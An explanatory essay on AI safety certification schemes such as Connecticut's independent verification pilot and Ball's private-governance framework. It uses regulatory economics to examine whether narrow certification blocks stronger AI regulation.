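# How narrow AI safety certification can block stronger regulation

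## Narrow AI safety certification and the argument that it blocks stronger rules

In AI safety certification, an independent body checks an AI company or one of its products against a written standard and vouches for the result. Connecticut enacted such a scheme in the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). From October 2027, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private bodies to verify AI models. A developer that wants a certificate submits a model to one of these bodies for testing, normally at the developer's expense. If the model passes and someone later sues the developer over an injury or damaged property, the developer can show the certificate to the court.

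Narrow certification attests safety for a limited set of firms, harms or tests. One worry is that it may block stronger regulation, meaning rules that are wider in scope, higher in standard or better enforced. Firms that gain from the scheme, such as certified developers, may defend it, and lawmakers may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Stronger regulation may then fail where it would otherwise have passed. But it is also reasonable to think that a narrow scheme could help stronger regulation, because enforcing a demanding safety law requires people who know how to test AI systems, and a modest scheme is one way to train and pay them.

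### The basic design

Connecticut's act calls its private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs, a name now used for the whole approach. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) set out a detailed version, drawing on an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for competing, licensed private regulators. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical credibility and independence from the industry. Developers may then opt in. The private body publishes safety and security standards, audits the developer against them once a year and certifies it. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort liability (suits for compensation) when someone else misuses its model and causes harm.

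The safe harbour does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it for non-compliance. The commission oversees the private bodies, and if it revokes a body's licence, every developer that body certified immediately loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball chose this blunt penalty to give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

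Connecticut offers much less. A certificate there serves only as evidence in private suits over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms within the scope that the state approved for that certifier. It can't be used in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a developer also can't use it in private suits if the developer acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make a correction that the certifier required. The act doesn't specify how much weight a judge or jury should give an admitted certificate. The pilot ends on March 31, 2031, and the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after the provision takes effect.

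Other legislatures are trying variants. California's SB 813, which Sen. Jerry McNerney describes as a voluntary and flexible framework for IVOs, takes effect in January 2027. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay's main complaint is that developers in these schemes would typically choose and pay their own certifiers.

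### What a certificate is, and what makes it narrow

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests, usually by issuing a mark or label, that an organisation or its staff, systems or products meet specified objective standards. The certifier typically needs accreditation from a body above it.

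Certification differs from licensing, auditing and voluntary commitments. A firm may not legally operate without a licence, but nobody needs an IVO's certificate to release a model in Connecticut. In Ball's design, the government licenses the certifiers. An audit is an examination that can end in a list of findings without a verdict, while a certificate is a verdict, commonly based on an audit. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, which no outsider vouches for. The FRONTIER Act's version of certification would be closest to a compulsory audit.

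A scheme can be narrow in four respects, and it may well be narrow in one and broad in another.

A certification scheme can be narrow in which firms it covers. A voluntary scheme covers only the firms that volunteer. Ball also limits his scheme to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, partly because there are few such developers and the state can monitor them without adding much staff or expertise.

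Ball's scheme covers physical injury and property loss, and he wants the statute to forbid the commission from considering other harms unless the legislature adds a matching protection from lawsuits. For instance, a scheme that also certified developers against algorithmic bias would have to protect them from liability under civil rights law. Each expansion of the safety test would therefore require a further cut in liability. Connecticut's IVOs, by contrast, may assess models for data privacy harms, but the certificate helps developers only in suits over injury and property, not in suits over privacy.

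Certificates also differ in the evidence behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud all hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to the policy institute CEPA. An outside auditor has confirmed that each company has a process for identifying and managing risks, but not that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. Connecticut requires more. An IVO must name an acceptable level for each risk, a metric and a target, and must describe how it will check that verified models keep meeting them. However, the IVO proposes those levels itself, and the state approves or rejects its application.

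The last respect is what happens when a developer fails. In a voluntary scheme, it loses the reward but can keep selling. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, emphasizes this in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, arguing that private bodies have no power to stop a reckless release and that the real sanction comes afterwards, when victims sue.

Narrowness is not a defect in itself. Ball deliberately keeps the commission's powers narrow to prevent political interference and gradual expansion into other subjects.

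### Crowding out, lock-in and capture

Crowding out means that a weaker measure makes a stronger one less likely than it would otherwise have been. Write N for the adoption of a narrow scheme and S for the adoption of stronger regulation within some period, say ten years. Crowding out is then the claim that

P(S | N) < P(S | not N)

where both probabilities concern the same legislature facing the same events. That condition does a lot of work. A comparison of Connecticut with a state that has no AI law would mostly measure how the politics of the two states differ.

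Suppose a state has a 30% chance of passing a strong law without a certification scheme and a 20% chance with one. The scheme crowds out the strong law, even though the law might still pass. If the chances were instead 2% and 1%, the scheme would halve the chance of a strong law but lower it by only one percentage point, and a fairly small amount of real protection from the scheme could make up for that.

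Lock-in is a separate problem, in which a scheme lasts because removing it has become costly or politically hard, even if it serves the public badly. Regulatory capture is different again. It occurs when an industry's influence leads regulation to serve that industry at the public's expense. The usual explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 argument *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises. A few firms with a lot at stake in a rule have stronger reasons to try to influence it than many consumers who each have little at stake, so capture should be expected.

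These three often travel together, which makes them easy to confuse. Some cases pull them apart.

Suppose Connecticut's evaluation finds that verified models cause fewer injuries, and the legislature makes the pilot permanent. Certified firms will be pleased, and the scheme may last for decades without being locked in. It is locked in only if the legislature could not have dropped it had the evaluation gone badly.

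An agency captured by industry can still tighten its rules. The legal research institute LawAI observes that any given compliance burden hurts small startups more than large incumbents. Large firms with influence over an agency may therefore want a heavier burden. That would be capture without crowding out, since the standard goes up.

The hardest case to judge is a weak law in a place where no stronger one could have passed. Such a law falls short of what its critics wanted, but it did not block a stronger one. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with stringent duties for developers of major models, in 2024. SB 813, the certification bill, came to the legislature the following year, so it could not have caused the veto. Whether SB 813 makes a second attempt at something like SB 1047 less likely is a separate and fair question.

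Even when a weak rule doesn't crowd out a stronger one, it can do damage by changing how companies develop AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, the creator of a general-purpose AI system then chooses how safe and how capable to make it, and specialist firms adapt it to particular uses. In this model, weak regulation that binds only the specialists can backfire, while stronger, well-placed rules on both the creator and the specialists can leave them all better off.

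### The argument in five premises

Critics of private AI governance seldom lay the whole argument out. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. The narrow scheme gives some firms an advantage that they would not have without it.
2. Stronger rules would reduce that advantage, and the firms are able to act on this.
3. The scheme lowers the demand for anything more, among the public or among lawmakers.
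4. Law and institutions make the scheme hard to replace.
5. Stronger rules would otherwise have been achievable.

The advantage in premise 1 is what economists call a rent, profit that a firm earns because of a rule or barrier rather than a better or cheaper product. A favoured firm is one that is better off under the scheme than with no scheme. The size of the rent will vary greatly. Ball's safe harbour could be worth a great deal to a developer facing mass lawsuits, whereas Connecticut's evidence rule might be worth very little, in which case a firm would not spend much to defend it.

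Premise 2 claims that stronger rules would remove certified firms' advantage and that these firms can lobby. People tend to notice only the second claim, which is plainly true, but the first does not follow from it. A new law that raised the standard and kept the legal protection might suit a large certified developer very well if its smaller rivals could no longer qualify.

The argument can survive the loss of some premises because they describe three separate routes to crowding out. Premises 1 and 2 together describe the first, in which favoured firms fight reform. Premise 3 describes a second, which would work even if every certified firm were indifferent to what the legislature did next, and premise 4 describes a third. Showing that AI companies do not lobby against stronger rules would therefore rule out only the first route. All three routes depend on premise 5, because neither lobbying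 nor complacency can displace a law that was never going to pass.

Leicht makes much of this argument in his article. His most interesting point, which supports premise 4, is that a state that relies on certification has a reason to leave its liability law in poor shape. Developers weigh the trouble of certification against the risk of being sued under unpredictable law. If the legislature reformed liability so that careful developers had little to fear, they would have much less reason to seek a certificate, so reform becomes, in Leicht's word, "counterproductive". He adds that governments would have less incentive to understand the technology in detail, and that lawmakers would grow complacent, which is premise 3. He does not argue that certified firms would fight to keep the scheme. He also offers no case in which any of this has happened with AI, so his argument is a carefully reasoned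 forecast.

Compulsory insurance raises the same worry. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes it for a few major AI developers, and lists the crowding out of ex ante regulation (rules that apply before any harm occurs) among the objections he must answer.

### The rival view

The case for starting with narrow certification is that stronger laws cannot work without it. Experts who understand both AI and certification are "too few and too far between", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and a government without them cannot provide oversight. Private certifiers could train these experts, but they invest only where they expect paying customers. An early scheme would supply those customers. Certifiers would then hire staff, write tests and learn which tests work, so a legislature could later require certification that already exists. The institute points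 out that the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, depends on a well-developed certification industry.

Some features of Connecticut's pilot fit this story. IVOs must share data with the department and report to it every year, and the department must recommend legislation based on its evaluation. The nonprofit Fathom, which wrote model legislation for IVOs, calls the pilot a "proof of concept". These sources are not fully independent of one another. Hadfield contributed to the institute's report, inspired Ball's paper and praised the Connecticut bill in Fathom's press release. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

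Private overseers may even support stricter laws. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes lobbied governments for tighter regulation of the activities they insure. But insurers, unlike IVOs, pay when a customer causes a disaster, which is why AI Frontiers prefers insurance.

Ball gives an example of a narrow rule that expanded quickly, although he presents it as a warning. The Biden administration's controls on chip exports to China began as a "small yard, high fence" around a few products. Smugglers and intermediaries got chips through anyway, and within about two years the administration was regulating the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide. But export controls don't reward the firms they regulate, and visible evasion drove the expansion. A certificate that firms like holding does reward them, and it may not produce the visible evasion that led to stronger export controls.

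Supporters of the rival view do not always acknowledge that Fathom presents independent verification as an *alternative* to "command and control" regulation, or that Ball argues at length that a central government regulator would be the wrong tool. If the pilot succeeds on their terms, the likely next steps are to make it permanent, have other states recognize it and perhaps make it compulsory. A compulsory scheme with broader tests would be stronger regulation, since it would cover more firms and more harms, but it would not satisfy someone who wants an agency with the power to halt a release. Leicht would accept private governance if the state builds its own expertise at the same time, which puts him closer to the Schwartz Reisman Institute than either is to Ball.

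## How a narrow rule can favour some firms

Premise 1 claims that some AI companies benefit overall from certification, even though getting certified takes time and money. Economists explained how a firm can profit from being regulated long before anyone proposed certifying AI, and their explanations fit some kinds of certification much better than others.

### Why an industry may want regulation

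In 1971, Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* started from the fact that governments, unlike companies, can coerce people. An industry may try to use that power for itself in four ways. It can ask for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes (butter producers would want less margarine), or help in fixing prices.

Stigler expected a politically powerful industry to prefer entry control to cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every newcomer. Regulators could be very diligent about keeping newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since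 its creation in 1938.

Stigler's most useful case for thinking about AI is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found that these limits, which look like a neutral technical rule to protect roads, were tighter in states where the average rail journey was short. Railways had the most to lose in those states because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. That difference seems unrelated to road damage. The railways didn't get everything they wanted, though. States with many farm trucks had looser limits, and so did states with good roads, at least for four-wheel trucks.

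A technical standard for AI could work the same way. Suppose a certifier required developers to monitor every use of a model after release. Developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run a model) could never qualify, however safe their models were.

Stigler thought that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" and that burdensome regulation is the exception. A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that a rule can do real good for health or safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which big companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their compliance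 costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Premise 1 needs only Peltzman's version. An AI certificate could be honest, useful and well designed, and still hand some developers a rent.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) takes Stigler's reasoning much further. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written specifically for AI, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to the general law of torts, contracts and fraud. People who oppose narrow certification because they want a tougher AI statute can't easily use his argument, since it counts against both.

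Connecticut's scheme offers none of Stigler's four benefits directly. It pays developers nothing, and an uncertified developer can still sell its models. Any advantage it gives particular firms would have to be indirect.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) gave the standard account in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They model a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sets the price, the small firms sell as much as is profitable at that price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If the small firms' costs rise, they sell less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm and lets it charge more without losing sales.

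The rule pays for the dominant firm if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. To see when that happens, let *s* be the number of extra units that the small firms would supply if the price rose by a dollar, and *d* the number of units by which customers would cut their purchases. If the rule adds *c* to the small firms' cost of making one more unit, then the dominant firm can raise its price by about

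c × s / (s + d)

Suppose a rule adds $3 a unit to the small firms' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's, and that *s* is 200 and *d* is 100. The price rises by $2, so the dominant firm makes an extra dollar on every unit. If customers are more willing to do without the product, so that *d* is 600, the price rises by only 75 cents and the dominant firm makes 25 cents less on every unit. Raising rivals' costs therefore helps a dominant firm most when customers are unwilling to do without the product.

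Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. The dominant firm doesn't have to sacrifice profit at the start, and it gains even if every rival survives. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

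A safety audit that costs every AI developer $2 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that makes $10 billion a year, and 20% of the revenue of one that makes $10 million. This difference alone doesn't show that the large developer gains anything.

Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory deals with variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. But an annual audit is a fixed cost, the same whether the model answers a thousand questions or a billion. A small developer that has paid for its audit has no new reason to raise its prices or turn customers away. If the audit costs $2 million, a small developer that earned $3 million in profit before now earns $1 million and competes as hard as ever. The large developer has also paid $2 million and gained nothing in return.

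The large developer gains only if the audit drives rivals out of the market or discourages new ones from entering. A small developer that made $1 million a year before the audit now loses $1 million a year and will probably close. If the large developer picks up half of that rival's $10 million in sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns an extra $2 million, exactly enough to pay for its own audit. It would come out ahead if a second small rival closed. The audit can therefore favour the large developer, but only where small rivals earn too little to absorb its cost and their customers have few other suppliers to choose from.

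The example also assumes that both developers pay the same fee, which favours the theory. A company with a dozen models and thousands of staff would presumably take longer to audit than a start-up with one model. Under a voluntary scheme like Connecticut's, a developer that can't afford the audit can go without it.

Large AI developers already have bigger advantages than a certification rule gives them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run. An audit fee hardly matters at that scale. They expected quite intense competition among less capable models, where a fee might decide which firms stay in business. If they are right, rents from certification are also harder to detect, because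 a leading developer may be very profitable due to its scale, and its profits alone won't show whether a certification scheme has added to them.

### What remains when small firms are exempt

Many laws on frontier AI exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act would bind only the largest. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* notes that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold by the amount of computation and that California's SB 1047 set one by the money invested. Under an exemption like this, the developer with $10 million in revenue pays nothing, and the large developers appear to lose because only their costs go up.

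The exemptions for small developers fit Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and usually get better terms as a result. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. This was consistent with his view that the industry as a whole gained from the quotas. But an exemption removes the simplest form of raising rivals' costs, so any advantage for a large developer has to come from the rewards attached to the certificate.

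Protection from lawsuits is the reward most likely to matter. Suppose that a certificate costs $2 million a year and cuts a developer's expected legal losses by a tenth. A developer that expects to lose $100 million a year in court saves $10 million and comes out $8 million ahead. One that expects to lose $100,000 would save only $10,000, so it wouldn't buy the certificate. Only the large developer gains, even though the scheme doesn't raise the small one's costs. How much a real legal protection would save depends on its terms, and Connecticut's evidence rule could cut expected losses by far less than a tenth.

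Some of that $8 million may not be rent. If the audit led the developer to fix a dangerous fault, the developer would have faced fewer lawsuits even without the shield. The rent is only what the certificate saves beyond the savings from that fix.

The rule could also give large developers an advantage in getting insurance and government contracts, if insurers or public buyers start to ask for the certificate. An exempt small developer would have no certificate to show when it bids for a contract. To compete, it would have to volunteer for the same $2 million audit and take on the 20% burden that the exemption had removed.

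Reputation can favour certified firms in a similar way, since a hospital choosing between two models may pick the certified one. The developer has earned that sale if its model is safer, but the sale is a rent if the other model is just as safe and its maker couldn't afford the audit.

The last candidate is the threshold itself, since a small developer will have to cross it if it succeeds. Stigler predicted that regulation would often slow the growth of new firms as well as their entry. This effect is easy to exaggerate for a threshold based on revenue. A developer that reaches a threshold of $500 million and must then buy a $2 million audit pays 0.4% of its revenue, which is unlikely to deter it from growing. The duties would have to cost about $50 million before a sensible company considered staying below the threshold. A threshold based on computation or spending is more worrying, because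 a well-funded start-up can cross it with its first large model, before it has any revenue.

Of these advantages, the liability shield seems to deserve the most attention, because its value grows with a developer's exposure to lawsuits. The others depend on what buyers and insurers decide, or on where a legislature sets a cutoff.

### When the rule falls on someone else

A company can also gain from a rule that doesn't apply to it, as Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The paper describes a four-step game between the developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that might adapt it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes.

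1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer decides how safe and how capable to make the model, and pays for the work.
3. The specialist decides how much safety and capability to add, and pays for that.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue in an agreed proportion.

Either company can also refuse to take part. In an earlier version of the model, they bargain over the split just after the regulator's announcement.

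The simplest case leaves out capability. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4 in revenue, split evenly between the two companies, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each company adds 1 unit, because beyond that point its costs would rise faster than its share of the revenue. The product's safety level is then 2, and each company receives 4 in revenue and spends 1, for a profit of 3.

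Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.8, which is below what the companies reach with no rule. The rule makes the product less safe, because the developer knows that the specialist has to reach 1.8 no matter what it starts with. The developer stops spending on safety and collects half the revenue, 3.6. The specialist does all the safety work at a cost of 3.24, which leaves it 0.36 from its half of the revenue, just enough to make the business worth continuing.

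Results for two stricter rules, with the same numbers, appear in the last two rows.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 2, specialist must reach 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

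The rule that covers both companies doubles the safety of the product and leaves each of them better off than with no rule. Without it, each spends too little on safety because it pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue from it. Both would gain if both spent more, but neither can trust the other to follow through unless a rule requires it. Laufer and his co-authors compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and call the rule a commitment device.

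The third row matters most for premise 1. A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer contributes only enough to stop the specialist from quitting and takes all the profit. The developer earns 6.6, compared with 4 under the rule that covers both, so it would have reason to oppose extending the rule to itself. Under the weak rule, it earns only 3.6 and would welcome the extension.

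The weak-rule result holds beyond this example. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that a rule can backfire in every game where costs are quadratic (they rise with the square of the effort) and the companies would put some effort into both safety and capability without regulation. A rule backfires only if the level it requires is at or below what the companies would have reached anyway, and never if it covers the developer alone.

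Given that last finding, the model does not predict that Connecticut's scheme or Ball's would backfire, because both certify developers. Its warning applies better to a certificate for medical or legal products built on an AI model that nobody has checked. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while giving their suppliers no duty at all. He adds that the model, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, does not measure the effect of any existing law.

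The model also has only one developer. In a market with several, a specialist could switch to another developer if its current one stopped working on safety, and the risk of losing that business might deter the developer from stopping.

### What happened when Europe's privacy law took effect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives some idea of these effects in practice. Regulators could enforce it from May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the law affected companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and similar services. These vendors often handle visitors' personal data, so each one is a legal risk to the website that uses it.

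The researchers took the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, about 27,000 sites after removing overlaps and failures. They visited each site once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. Software recorded which vendors the browser contacted on each visit, and the researchers then compared each site's results across visits.

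A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three quarters of the fall came within a couple of days of the deadline, which makes it hard to attribute to another cause. Big vendors lost less than small ones. Concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and by 25% in advertising. The index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares and runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration fell by 6% when Google and Facebook were left out of the calculation.

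The 17% rise in concentration took the index from 146 to 171, and American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. (Some of the narrower categories were already well above that threshold.) By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and the overall concentration had returned to their starting levels. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, still had 6% fewer vendors per site and 6% more concentration. Two much smaller categories, tools for improving a site's design and native ads (which imitate a site's own content), also ended the year with fewer vendors per site and more concentration. Native ads had 13% fewer vendors per site and 10% more concentration. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), keeps the headline figures of 15% and 17%.

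Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later numbers because the GDPR reached almost every website with European visitors, leaving no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. The use of vendors had been growing for years and may have recovered for reasons unrelated to the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have become less cautious. The evidence for a short-run rise in concentration is convincing, but no one knows whether the rise would have lasted under serious enforcement.

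The finding most relevant to AI certification is that the large vendors gained share because of choices the websites themselves made. The websites had to cut their legal risk, and they seem to have trusted large vendors either to comply with the law or to provide a better service. Concentration increased similarly among sites that asked visitors for consent and sites that didn't, which also suggests that the websites' own choices were responsible. A hospital or bank worried about its liability for an AI product could well do the same and buy from the best-known developer.

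But the GDPR is a broad, compulsory law with large fines that directly discourages companies from sharing data, whereas Connecticut's scheme is voluntary and restricts nothing. More importantly, a certificate might weaken the preference for big names. Website owners in 2018 could not easily check whether a small vendor obeyed the law, so they used size as a substitute for proof. A respected certificate would give a small AI developer that proof. Whether certification would concentrate the market or open it up therefore depends a good deal on whether small developers can afford to take part.

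### Who else gains

Companies that help AI developers comply with a rule may also gain from it. The GDPR study found that one group of vendors, those that help websites comply with privacy law, grew throughout. Their use more than doubled by the end of 2018, from only about one site in fifty. Their market also became much more concentrated, with the index rising from 3,825 to 5,985. For AI, the equivalent companies would sell software that tests models, keeps records for auditors or monitors a model after release.

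Certifiers have more at stake. If ten developers each paid $2 million for an annual audit, certifiers would earn $20 million a year. That is trivial to the largest developers, but it could be a small certifier's entire income, which would disappear if the legislature dropped the scheme. Connecticut will approve at most five certifiers, so those approved early also benefit from something close to the entry control that Stigler described. A compulsory scheme would bring them more customers, while a government agency that did the testing itself might leave them with none.

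Consultants gain from almost any rule that companies find hard to follow. They can help developers prepare for an audit, and a vague or changing standard often gives them more work than a clear, stable one. Unlike certifiers, they would probably do just as well if a government agency took over certification.

Insurers could both gain and lose from a narrow rule. A trustworthy certificate would help them decide which developers to cover and how much to charge. But they sell protection against lawsuits, and a developer with a strong liability shield needs less of it. Insurers might therefore want the audit without the shield, even though many developers accept the audit to get the shield.

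## When favoured firms oppose stronger rules and when they support them

An AI developer might earn $100 million a year with no safety rules, $130 million under a narrow certificate that protects it from some lawsuits, and $90 million under a strong safety law that replaces the certificate. Stopping the strong law would then be worth $10 million a year to the developer before the certificate exists and $40 million a year once it holds one.

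This is the resistance from favoured firms that premise 2 describes. The strong law is just as costly to comply with as before. The developer fights harder only because it also has a $30 million rent to lose:

(100 − 90) + (130 − 100) = 10 + 30 = 40

How much a developer stands to lose from a stronger law can determine whether it lobbies against it. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and cuts the chance that the law is in force next year by five percentage points. If the developer would lose $10 million with the law in force, the campaign is worth $500,000 to it, so it does not lobby. If it would lose $40 million, the campaign is worth $2 million, so it lobbies.

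But a strong law might also remove competitors that can't meet its standard. If that raises the developer's profit to $140 million, the developer supports the law. The table also includes a case in between, where the developer makes $120 million under the strong law.

| Profit under the strong law | Developer without a certificate | Developer with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | Loses $10 million, opposes | Loses $40 million, opposes |
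| $120 million | Gains $20 million, supports | Loses $10 million, opposes |
| $140 million | Gains $40 million, supports | Gains $10 million, supports |

The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a strong law, because there the certificate turns a firm that would have supported the law into an opponent. In the other two rows, it only strengthens existing opposition or weakens existing support.

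All of this assumes that the strong law removes the certificate's reward. If the legislature kept the legal protection and its value stayed at $30 million, the developer in the first row would earn $120 million under the strong law, and its stake in stopping that law would fall back to $10 million.

### Taxi licences and the transitional gains trap

The firms that defend a scheme may not be the ones that profited from it. The economist Gordon Tullock explained why in 1975, using taxi licences as his main example.

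Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, so that each licence brings its owner an extra $60,000 a year. The first owners, who got their licences cheaply, do very well. When they sell, a buyer who wants a return of 5% will pay up to $1.2 million for that extra income, the price New York licences reached at their peak, according to Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*. After paying that much, the new owner earns no more than they would from another investment with a 5% return. Holcombe (2019) makes the general point in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* that the present value of the rents becomes part of the price of the asset one must own to collect them.

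If the city now abolishes the limit, the new owner loses $1.2 million, and the people who made the money have already left. The blog post *No transitional gains traps* (2012) explains that eventually nobody who holds a permit has earned an unusual return from it. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. The scheme produces gains only once, at the start, and whoever owns the permits when it ends bears the losses. These owners will fight hard against abolition, and they have a decent argument that it would be unfair to them.

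Kay (2004) argued in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that the damage from licensing systems like this was irreversible. New York couldn't deregulate without wiping out the savings of drivers who owned their cabs. A gradual phase-out wouldn't work well either, since few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. Dublin partly solved the problem by giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

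Kay was too pessimistic, at least about taxis. Companies such as Uber entered the market without licences, and the Troy Messenger column argues that they drove fares down to roughly what they would have been without regulation. The trap made it hard for cities to repeal the limit, but new competitors could still bypass it.

Taxi owners then asked for more regulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Taxi Owners' Roadblocks Un-Fare*, which opposes taxi regulation, describes how the Boston Taxi Owners Association sued the governor of Massachusetts to make ride-hailing services obey the heavier rules that applied to taxis. So firms with a narrow privilege may well support extending a rule if the extension covers only their competitors.

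Unlike a taxi licence, an AI certificate can't be bought from its holder, and a state needn't limit how many developers qualify. But Tullock thought that an unlimited credential could create a milder version of the trap. His example in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986) was the state university in South Carolina. Its first graduates benefited because few people had degrees. As more students enrolled, the advantage shrank until the typical new student would have done about as well by going straight to work. Closing the university would still have hurt the students who were halfway through, though past graduates would eventually have gained as their degrees became rarer.

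The trap applies more directly to people who buy shares in certified developers. If a certificate adds $30 million a year to a company's profit and investors want a return of 10%, they will pay about $300 million more for the company. These buyers will resist losing the certificate even though they never received a windfall. Connecticut's cap of five approved certifiers makes each approval more like a taxi licence, because anyone who buys an approved certifier will presumably pay extra for its protected position.

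### How firms adapt to a rule and then pay to keep it

In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) point out a gap in the usual story about interest groups defending old policies. An industry strong enough to keep a subsidy should also have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so the policy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. The same objection applies to crowding out. If certified developers can block a strong law, perhaps they could have blocked it without the certificate.

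Coate and Morris argue that firms adapt to a policy and can't recover what they spent on adapting. In their model, a firm chooses between an ordinary line of business and one that the policy favours, and it pays a cost each time it switches. The model has two periods, and in the second the firm can offer a politician money to adopt the policy.

Suppose the firm earns $100 million in the ordinary line. In the favoured line, it earns $130 million with the policy and $80 million without it. Switching costs $10 million. If the firm starts the second period in the ordinary line, the policy is worth

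130 − 10 − 100 = $20 million

to it. If it has already switched, it would earn $130 million with the policy, and without the policy it would switch back and earn $100 million less the $10 million cost. The policy is now worth

130 − (100 − 10) = $40 million.

The difference is twice the switching cost, because the firm has already paid to move in and would have to pay again to move out.

The politician in the model cares about the country's total wealth as well as his own income. Suppose the policy costs the public $70 million, and he values a dollar for himself as much as a dollar for the country. If the firm hasn't switched yet, adopting the policy reduces total wealth by $50 million, so he will accept no less than that, but the firm will offer at most $20 million. If the firm has already switched, the policy reduces total wealth by only $30 million and the firm would pay up to $40 million,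 so the two can make a deal. With these numbers, the firm switches in the first period only if the policy is in force then. The policy therefore exists in the second period if and only if it existed in the first.

This effect disappears when switching is free, so it matters how much money a firm has spent on adapting to a scheme and can't get back. A developer that pays for a yearly test in Connecticut has sunk very little. One that has redesigned its release process, customer contracts and insurance around a certificate has sunk a lot more, and might resist a law that made this work useless.

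In the model Coate and Morris published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999, the public can't make a counter-offer to the politician, and voters can't respond to a bad policy by electing someone harder to buy. Coate and Morris acknowledge that allowing either response could undo their result.

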